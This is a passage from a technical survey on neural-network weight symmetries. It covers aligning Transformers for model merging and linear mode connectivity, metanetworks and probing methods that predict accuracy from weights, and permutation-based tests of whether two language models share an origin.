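Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small ReLU networks that no reordering of neurons can connect. Both have two hidden layers of two neurons and classify points in a square by whether x is negative and y is positive. Network A processes y in its first layer and x in its second, and network B does the reverse.

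On the square, where x and y lie between −1 and 1, both networks in fact compute exactly the same function,

−relu(x) − relu(−y).

Yet if we average the two networks without reordering their neurons, the incoming weights of both hidden layers cancel and the output is −1 everywhere. Each layer has two possible orders, which gives four combinations. Ainsworth and colleagues checked that all four leave a barrier, so here the failed search does prove that no order works.

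These networks differ by an equivalence that moves a feature from one layer to another, which no permutation can do. The example doesn't contradict the conjecture, because its weights are hand-picked and the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find. But it does mean that the conjecture depends on training as well as on the architecture's symmetries.

### Aligning attention heads

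Averaging two attention layers can fail even when their heads are in the right order, because matching heads may use different bases. For example, a head of size one whose query and key weights are both 1 has the same query-key product as one whose weights are both −1, but averaging their weights gives a product of zero.

In 2025 Binchi Zhang and others used rotations of queries and keys, and of values and outputs, to align Transformers before merging them. Rotations are convenient because the query and key matrices then change in the same way. To align head B with head A, one looks for the orthogonal matrix M that minimizes

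|Q_A − Q_B M|² + |K_A − K_B M|²,

where Q and K are the query and key matrices, and |·|² adds up the squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution from a singular value decomposition. For a general invertible M, there is no such simple solution.

Rotations would be enough to align the heads if training balanced the weights perfectly. If two heads have the same full-rank query-key product and QᵀQ = KᵀK in each, they can differ only by an orthogonal matrix. Gradient flow with weight decay approaches this balance (discussed in the section on conserved quantities). Adam may not, so searching over all invertible matrices can still improve the alignment.

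Tran and colleagues align two attention layers in two stages. They first pair the heads by solving an assignment problem that compares their query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on the basis. They then align the bases within each pair, starting from the best orthogonal matrix and improving it by gradient descent. With RoPE, which allows fewer basis changes, the query-key alignment splits into a separate small problem for each plane of coordinates.

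Before comparing the query-key products, the method subtracts each row's mean, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. But the subtraction changes a token's score in proportion to the sum of the token's entries, so it leaves the output unchanged only if that sum is the same for all tokens. This flaw affects only the choice of head order, and the chosen orders were good. Their average rank was between 2.2 and 4.7 among the 24 possible orders in six-layer, four-head models that differed only in the first attention layer.

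The change of basis mattered more than the order of the heads. Reordering the heads without changing their bases left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. Adding the best rotation reduced this to 10% to 16%, and gradient descent reduced it to 7% to 12%. These comparisons change one part of the alignment at a time, so they are good evidence that the choice of basis causes most of the barrier in such a layer.

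### Rotating the residual stream

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* aligns complete models, including the residual stream. It sorts the transformations into four classes: permutations, semi-permutations (which can also split a ReLU neuron or an attention head into weighted parts), orthogonal matrices and invertible matrices. Semi-permutations are not all orthogonal, although the paper describes each class as a subset of the next. Splitting one unit into two halves uses the column (½, ½), whose length is 0.71, while every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1.

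The method starts from weight matching, then adjusts the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The original models' functions stay the same throughout. The tests used two kinds of six-layer model with eight heads: vision Transformers trained on CIFAR images and a small GPT-2 trained on BookCorpus. The barriers were:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
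|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only permutations of the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the rotation, which removed the rest of the barrier for the vision models and about three quarters of it for GPT-2. GPT-2's remaining barrier of 0.41 is still noticeable, since it multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 1.5.

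Learning hardly changed the orders of heads and feedforward neurons. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation that weight matching had found. When learning didn't start from the weight-matching solution, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data, so the outcome depends on the starting point as well as the symmetries used.

### Models with billions of parameters

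In June 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applied learned alignment to public models. It also adjusts the bases inside attention heads and transforms both models instead of only one. Its main results are:

| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, images | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
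| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

For ViT-L, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the line between the two aligned networks, which scored 86% and 83% themselves. For OLMo-7B, the barrier that remained after alignment multiplied perplexity by 4.6, so size alone doesn't determine how well two models align.

The paper proves that transforming only one model can always replace transforming both, up to a change that doesn't affect the averaged model's function. Yet for ViT-B, the two-sided search reached a barrier of 0.82, while the one-sided search stopped at 1.05 and so missed a better one-sided alignment.

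The language models' low barriers are partly due to the text used for the alignment. The search minimized the loss on WikiText-103, and the barriers were measured on its test set. For Pythia-1B, perplexity is about 17.7 at both ends of the line, 13.0 a tenth of the way along, and 22.3 in the middle. The search probably caused the drop near the ends by adapting the intermediate models to WikiText, while the end models kept their original functions. From its lowest point on the line to the middle, the loss rises by 0.54, more than twice the reported barrier.

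The averaged models also lose accuracy on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the Pythia-1B model merged with the two-sided method scored 64.4%, compared with 83.9% for an original model and 35.5% for an unaligned average. On PIQA, which offers two answers to each question about everyday physical situations, the merged model scored 56.4% and the original 71.0%. Alignment therefore recovers part of the accuracy lost in averaging, but a low barrier on one dataset does not show that the merged model is as good as the originals.

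### Why Tran and colleagues found no connection

Tran and colleagues reported the opposite result for complete models trained on large datasets. They reinitialized selected parts of a Transformer and retrained them with different random seeds, keeping the rest frozen. Retraining only the first attention layer, or all attention layers, reliably gave connected models. Retraining the full model did so only on small datasets. It failed on ImageNet, WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word, even after they tried many head orders and seeds.

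The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity* | Tran and colleagues, full models | *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR, BookCorpus | ImageNet and large text datasets | ImageNet, the Pile and other large text datasets |
| Alignment | heads, feedforward neurons, stream rotation | heads and their bases, feedforward neurons | all of these |
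| Minimizes loss along the line | yes | no | yes |
| Outcome | barriers of 0 to 0.41 | no connection | barriers mostly below 1.2 |

The results probably conflict mostly because the studies used different alignment methods. Weight matching, which ignores the loss, also failed in the 2026 study of public models. It lowered the barrier only from 6.57 to 6.50 for ViT-B and raised it from 4.60 to 4.75 for Pythia-1B, whereas it had removed more than 70% of the barrier in the small CIFAR models. Comparing weights thus seems to work for small models but not for large pretrained ones, where a search guided by the loss can still find much better alignments.

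Frozen layers also make Tran's partial replacements easier to align. The frozen layers on either side of a new attention layer fix the coordinates of the residual stream, so neither version of the new layer needs to be rotated to match the other. When all the blocks are new, the coordinates are much less constrained. Tran and colleagues treat the rotation as a different variant of the problem for LayerNorm models, because it requires rewriting the normalization first.

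Tran and colleagues suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity. The ViT-L and Pythia results are evidence against this as a general rule, although even those models have nonzero barriers. In their conclusion, Tran and colleagues instead contrast encoder-only models, which they describe as consistently connected, with decoder-only language models. But the failures they report include vision Transformers on ImageNet, which are encoder-only. They also point out that no one can certify that an alignment is the best possible, so their result does not rule out the existence of alignments that connect the networks.

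### Networks built with fewer symmetries

One can also train networks that have fewer symmetries from the start, instead of searching for an alignment. In 2024 Derek Lim and others froze some of the weights at values that differ from neuron to neuron in one method, and used an activation function that mixes neurons in a fixed way in another.

Freezing some weights can prevent two neurons from being swapped. Suppose two neurons have two inputs each, with the first neuron's weight from the second input frozen at 0.8 throughout training and the second neuron's weight from the first input frozen at −0.5. Swapping the neurons would move the second neuron's trained weight into the position fixed at 0.8, so the swap is impossible unless that weight equals 0.8.

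Lim and others found linear connectivity between separately trained networks of this kind without aligning them. This is stronger evidence that symmetries cause barriers than a successful alignment would be, because nobody searched for a low-loss line after training. But the frozen weights also give each neuron a fixed identity that both training runs share. This may lead both runs to learn similar features, much as a common starting point would. The lower barriers may therefore not be due only to the missing symmetries.

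### Sampling without the copies

Bayesian methods average the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior, a distribution over weight settings. If the prior assigns equal density to all copies of a network, each solution appears in the posterior once for every permutation and sign flip.

In a tanh network, every weight setting has an equally probable copy in which a given hidden neuron's weights have the opposite sign. The posterior mean of each hidden neuron's weights is therefore zero, and a network with these mean weights gives the same output for every input. Averaging the predictions instead avoids this problem, because all the copies make the same predictions.

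In 2023 Jonas Wiese and others used these symmetries to reduce the computation needed for sampling. They proved that restricting the posterior to a region without symmetric copies leaves the predictions unchanged, and they derived an upper bound on the number of sampling runs needed to capture the different functions in the posterior. A sampler does not have to visit every copy, so the huge number of permutations is not in itself an obstacle to Bayesian prediction.

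Even after the copies are removed, the remaining solutions may not be connected, because several different functions can fit the data well and barriers between them can survive any reordering. Restricting the weights to one region also doesn't guarantee good averages, because two similar networks can lie on opposite sides of its boundary, as in the earlier example of sorting neurons by their biases.

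In 2024 Olivier Laurent and others extended the study of symmetries in posteriors to larger image classifiers. They examined permutations, which duplicate solutions, and rescalings, and challenged earlier assumptions about how rescaling interacts with weight decay. Their work bears on the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, who set rescaling aside because they expected training to balance the weights. If training stops before the weights are balanced, two networks can still differ by a rescaling even after their neurons are perfectly matched. For example, the neurons 3 relu(2x + 1) and 6 relu(x + 0.5) compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives 4.5 relu(1.5x + 0.75), which is 12.5% too large wherever the neuron is active.

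## Studies of large collections of trained networks

To study how weights relate to performance across networks, researchers train thousands of networks with varied settings and record the weights and test accuracy of each. They then use one part of the collection to fit a model that predicts accuracy from weights, and test it on the rest. Because these studies are observational, they can show that the weights contain information about accuracy, but not that a given feature of the weights causes high or low accuracy.

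### Accuracy from simple statistics

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks on four image datasets. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights and biases, but were trained with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay. For the networks trained on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, boosted decision trees that took all the weights as input predicted the networks' accuracy with an R² of 0.970, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

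The trees did even better, at 0.984, using just 56 numbers per network: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. Permuting the neurons doesn't change these statistics, but rescaling a ReLU neuron does.

The training settings offer a simpler explanation for part of this success. For example, excessive weight decay shrinks the weights and ruins accuracy, so a small variance can signal a failed run whatever the network computes. In three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing, and telling failed runs from successful ones is easier than ranking good networks. The networks also hardly overfitted, so Unterthiner and colleagues expect the collection to reveal more about training than about generalization.

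They used only one random seed per combination of settings, because if networks that differed only in their seed appeared in both the training and test sets, a predictor could score well by recognizing the settings. In an earlier collection with three seeds per combination, the generalization gap varied about a hundred times less between seeds than across the whole collection.

### Building permutations into the predictor

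Summary statistics don't record which neurons each weight connects. The full list of weights keeps this information, but the order of the neurons within each layer is arbitrary. These networks have three layers of 16 filters, so the filters can be ordered within their layers in (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, ways.

One remedy is to train the predictor on copies of each network with the neurons reordered. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) did this with an autoencoder, which compresses a network's weights into a short vector and reconstructs them from it. The simplest collection in the paper had 1,000 networks of 100 parameters each, trained to recognize four Tetris shapes. Training on reordered copies raised the R² of the reconstruction on unseen networks from 88.1% to 95.5% when reconstruction was the only objective, and from 49.2% to 72.9% when the objective also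 rewarded similar vectors for altered copies of the same network.

A metanetwork can instead respect permutations by construction. Take a single weight matrix W whose rows and columns can each be reordered. A linear layer that gives every entry the new value

a W_ij + b (mean of row i) + c (mean of column j) + d (mean of W),

with the same four coefficients everywhere, is equivariant: reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. With a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, the layer turns

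(1, 2; 3, 6) into (2.5, 3.5; 7.5, 10.5),

and if we swap the rows first, we get the same output with its rows swapped. For a 3-by-4 matrix, an unrestricted linear layer would need 144 coefficients. Stacking several such layers with activations in between and then averaging all the entries gives a prediction that doesn't depend on the order at all.

In 2023, Aviv Navon et al. and Allan Zhou et al. built metanetworks from layers of this type. In a full network, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer permutes the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next in the same way, so their layers also pass averages between neighbouring matrices.

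These designs need a new specification for each architecture. In 2024, Derek Lim et al. and Miltiadis Kofinas et al. represented the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as labels on the edges. The same update rule applies at every node, so one metanetwork can process different architectures. Ioannis Kalogeropoulos et al. and Viet-Hoang Tran et al. then designed metanetworks that also account for the rescaling and sign-flip symmetries of particular activation functions.

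Attention is harder to represent as a graph. According to *Interfaces and Modules*, the graph of Kofinas and others treats some relabellings as symmetries even though they mix coordinates of different heads and change the function, and it excludes some valid relabellings of the value coordinates.

### A metanetwork for Transformers

Tran and colleagues designed Transformer-NFN around their completeness theorem for attention layers. Its basic layer computes a polynomial of degree at most two in the weights, and the symmetries determine which terms can appear. For example, negating a head's query and key matrices together is a change of basis that would flip the sign of a term proportional to a single query weight, so that term's coefficient must be zero. Entries of the query-key and value-output products can appear, but their coefficients must be the same for every head because the heads can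 be reordered. The design does not account for the rescaling of ReLU neurons or the symmetries of layer normalization.

To test Transformer-NFN, they trained 62,756 small Transformers on MNIST digits and 63,796 on AG News, where the task is to identify a news text's topic. Each network has two blocks with two heads, and the blocks, as they define them, lack the skip connections of ordinary Transformers. Kendall's rank correlation τ between Transformer-NFN's predicted accuracy and actual accuracy was 0.905 on MNIST and 0.910 on AG News. The best of five simpler predictors reached 0.881 and 0.879. Ignoring ties, Transformer-NFN ordered about 95% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 94% for the best simpler predictor. Among the MNIST networks with accuracy above 80%, its lead in τ shrank to 0.004.

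None of the five baselines accounts for the symmetry of attention under changes of basis, but they also differ from Transformer-NFN in many other ways. The comparison therefore shows that the design works as a whole, but not how much the symmetries contribute.

### Does respecting the symmetries help?

A better test changes only how a predictor handles the symmetries. In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on neural fields, small networks that each store one image by computing its brightness at any given point. The predictor had to recognize the image from the field's weights. Each field had one hidden ReLU layer and stored either one of six shapes or an MNIST digit.

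To remove the rescaling symmetry, they divided each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiplied its outgoing weight by the same number. Both 3 relu(2x + 1) and 6 relu(x + 0.5) then become 6.71 relu(0.894x + 0.447). They also tested every predictor on altered fields, in which they had reordered the neurons and rescaled each by a factor between 1/16 and 16. The accuracies were:

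| Predictor's input | Shapes | Shapes, altered | Digits | Digits, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of weights | 32.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| List of weights, normalized and sorted | 71.7% | 71.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Unordered set of neurons | 96.7% | 20.0% | 68.5% | 20.0% |
| Unordered set of neurons, normalized | 95.0% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| The field's output at 81 points | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

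Normalizing and sorting the list more than doubled accuracy on the original fields. Most of this gain probably comes from sorting, because normalization alone made almost no difference to the set-based predictor, which got two fewer of 120 shapes right and one more of 200 digits. Networks trained in the same way presumably end up with similar scales, so normalization has little variation to remove. However, if someone rescales the neurons after training, a predictor that ignores their order but not their scale drops to 20% accuracy.

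Training the set-based predictor on altered copies only partly protected it. On digits, its accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 55.5% after the alterations, and 38% of its predictions changed.

Respecting more symmetries does not guarantee better predictions. *Interfaces and Modules* introduces the Universal Weight Encoder, which respects permutations but not attention's continuous basis changes. The test collection contains 1,200 vision Transformers, made by training each of 100 architectures with 12 combinations of data and learning rate. When ranking the 12 networks of an unseen architecture, the encoder reached an average τ of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best graph method and 0.34 for Transformer-NFN.

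This is not a reliable test of the basis changes either, because Transformer-NFN needed 1.18 billion parameters for these architectures and had only 516 training networks, and each method was trained only once. A comparison within the encoder is more informative. Removing the part that exchanges information between distant layers lowered the τ of a small version of the encoder from 0.71 to 0.33 without changing its symmetries.

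### Using a network's responses instead of its weights

Another approach, probing, avoids the symmetries altogether. A probing method feeds a network a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and makes its prediction from the outputs. Weights that compute the same function give the same outputs, so they get the same prediction. ProbeGen (Kahana and others, 2025) learns the probes together with the predictor. HiddenProbe, from *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026), also uses the activations of the hidden layers.

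The table compares these methods with metanetworks on three standard tasks. The first two are to recognize an MNIST digit or a Fashion-MNIST item of clothing from a neural field, and the third is to rank Unterthiner's CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navon and others | 85.7% | 67.1% | – |
| Zhou and others | 79.1% | 68.9% | 0.934 |
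| Kofinas and others | 92.4% | 72.7% | 0.935 |
| Kalogeropoulos and others | 96.6% | 80.8% | 0.941 |
| Universal Weight Encoder | 98.2% | 85.3% | 0.933 |
| ProbeGen | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 |
| HiddenProbe | 98.6% | 88.6% | 0.965 |

The method of Kalogeropoulos and others scores higher than that of Kofinas and others, which suggests that sign flips and rescalings are worth including. But the Universal Weight Encoder, which uses only permutations, does better on both image tasks. Most of these scores come from the methods' original papers, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gaps.

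HiddenProbe also beat Transformer-NFN on Transformer-NFN's own collection, scoring 0.920 on MNIST and 0.916 on AG News. ProbeGen did not beat it, scoring 0.898 and 0.885. ProbeGen also did worse than the method of Zhou and others at ranking networks trained on photographs of house numbers, scoring 0.873 against 0.931.

Sarangi and colleagues prove that for an analytic network with q parameters, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probe inputs distinguishes every pair of different functions the network can represent. A neural field with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 sine neurons and three outputs would need 2,503 probes to meet this bound, but their experiments used at most 256. With access to the hidden layers, one more probe than the largest layer width is enough for generic weights, though this theorem excludes sine activations.

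They give an explicit procedure for a single attention head. If the input is a single token x, its attention weight is 1 and the output is xB, so the outputs for d linearly independent tokens of dimension d determine the value-output product B. If B is invertible, the output for one longer input then determines the attention weights, and the logarithms of their ratios determine the query-key product.

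No finite set of probes works for all ReLU networks. Suppose that the probes are 0, 0.5 and 1. The function

relu(x − 0.1) − 2 relu(x − 0.2) + relu(x − 0.3)

is zero at all three, but 0.1 at x = 0.2. Shifting the bump to the right by 0.5 gives a different function with the same three outputs. More probes only force the bump to be narrower.

Unterthiner and colleagues wanted to learn about the structure of the weights, so they excluded predicting a network's accuracy by running it on held-out data, though they expected this to work very well. Probing runs the network on well-chosen inputs, which is close to a small test of this kind, so it addresses a somewhat different question.

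### Checking predictions with exact symmetries

HiddenProbe ignores the order of the neurons, but Cha and colleagues found that its use of hidden activations makes it sensitive to some other symmetries. Since the sine function repeats, adding a whole period to a neuron's total input doesn't change the neuron's output, but it does affect HiddenProbe, which uses the total input.

On 10,000 neural fields of CIFAR-10 images, shifts of one period changed 7.3% of HiddenProbe's predictions. Its accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 57.6%, because nearly as many predictions became right as became wrong. Shifts of three periods changed 22.0% of the predictions and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. The shifts did not change any of ProbeGen's predictions.

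The effect was larger in a separate experiment with the researchers' own fields, where one-period shifts lowered HiddenProbe's accuracy from 30.0% to 21.9%. Mapping each total input back to a single period removed this sensitivity and left accuracy at 29.3%. Sign flips still changed 19.1% of the predictions until the researchers also replaced the hidden activations with products that a sign flip doesn't affect.

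An invariant input can still be hard for a predictor to use. For the MNIST fields, a predictor trained on normalized and sorted hidden activations, together with the outgoing weights and output bias, recognized 38.7% of the digits. Combining the same numbers into the field's outputs before giving them to the predictor raised accuracy to 81.5%. The original input therefore already contained the information needed for this accuracy, but the predictor had not learned to combine it.

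Language models that receive weights as text need a further control because they can give different answers to the same question. Cha and colleagues gave 60 shape fields to two such models, Astra and Sol, three times unchanged and three times reordered and rescaled. Astra's accuracy was 88.3% on the originals and 81.1% on the altered fields, and Sol's was 86.7% and 79.4%. But two of Astra's answers to the same original field already differed in 13.3% of cases, compared with 15.7% between an original and its altered copy. For Sol, these rates were 16.7% and 20.9%. A test of whether the changes affected the distribution of answers was inconclusive for both models.

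### From small networks to large ones

A predictor that works within a collection may fail outside it, but Unterthiner and colleagues found that one trained on their small networks ranked much larger ResNets fairly well. The Universal Weight Encoder, trained on Transformers with up to 2.1 million parameters, reached a τ of 0.75 on architectures with about 2.8 to 9.1 million. However, all of these networks were vision Transformers trained on the same dataset with the same set of recipes. The encoder has also processed networks the size of GPT-2 Medium, but with random weights, to measure memory use.

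A metanetwork may also give different predictions for two networks that compute the same function but differ in width. For example, splitting the neuron 3 tanh(2x + 1) into two copies with outgoing weights of 1.5 each halves the average outgoing weight, which may change the prediction of a metanetwork that uses averages. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) adds such splitting to the changes that should not affect the prediction, and uses this requirement to design metanetworks that can be trained on small networks and applied to larger ones.

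For full-size models, the best results depend on a common starting point. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the weights of a single layer to predict which classes of images a model saw during fine-tuning. They studied four families of image models, each fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Summary statistics like Unterthiner's gave accuracies between 51% and 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. When they instead subtracted a learned reference, close to the average of the fine-tuned models, and probed the difference, accuracies were between 79% and 97%.

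The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning presumably leaves the neurons in the order they had in the pretrained model. If the models were trained separately, it would pair unrelated neurons. *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) lists weight symmetries, optimization noise and varying hyperparameters among the things that make it harder to learn about a model's training data from its weights.

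Collections of small networks can show that weights contain information about accuracy, and they allow fair comparisons between predictors, but they can't establish that the same pattern holds in large language models. Nobody has trained thousands of large language models from scratch with randomly chosen settings, and a pattern that mainly separates failed runs from successful ones would be of little use for models that all trained successfully. A correlation can even reverse, as the one between sharpness and generalization did between ImageNet and MNLI in da Silva's experiments.

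### Were two language models trained independently?

For one purpose, the arbitrary order of the neurons is useful evidence. If a company fine-tunes someone else's language model, the neurons normally keep their order, whereas two models trained from different random starts have unrelated orders. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. It works as follows:

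1. In each feedforward block, pair the neurons of model A with those of model B so that their incoming weights are as similar as possible.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the neurons' positions in A and the positions of their partners in B.
3. Convert the correlation to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent, and combine the p-values of all blocks.

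The p-values require no assumption about the training data. Random initialization makes every order of the neurons in a block equally likely, and reordering them before training with SGD or Adam has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. Every order is therefore still equally likely after training, so the pairing with an independent model's neurons is a random permutation.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs with a common origin. For Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, even after 750 billion tokens of further training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B.

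As a control, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random initializations. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82, so the test found no evidence that the models were related, despite their similar training. Comparing outputs was unreliable, because CodeLlama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's did, even though CodeLlama derives from Llama 2 and the first Llama was trained separately.

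Independence here refers only to the starting weights. A model trained from a new random start to imitate another model's outputs counts as independent. The test also fails if the neurons are reordered after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

For such cases they devised a second test, which uses the two input vectors of each channel in a gated block, the gate vector and the "up" vector. It pairs the channels of the two models once by their responses to the gate vectors and once by their responses to the "up" vectors. Reordering the channels changes both pairings in the same way, so the pairings still agree if the models are related. This test has no exact guarantee, but its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and were close to zero for all the related ones. It also works on individual layers of models with different sizes,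 and they used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had made each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.
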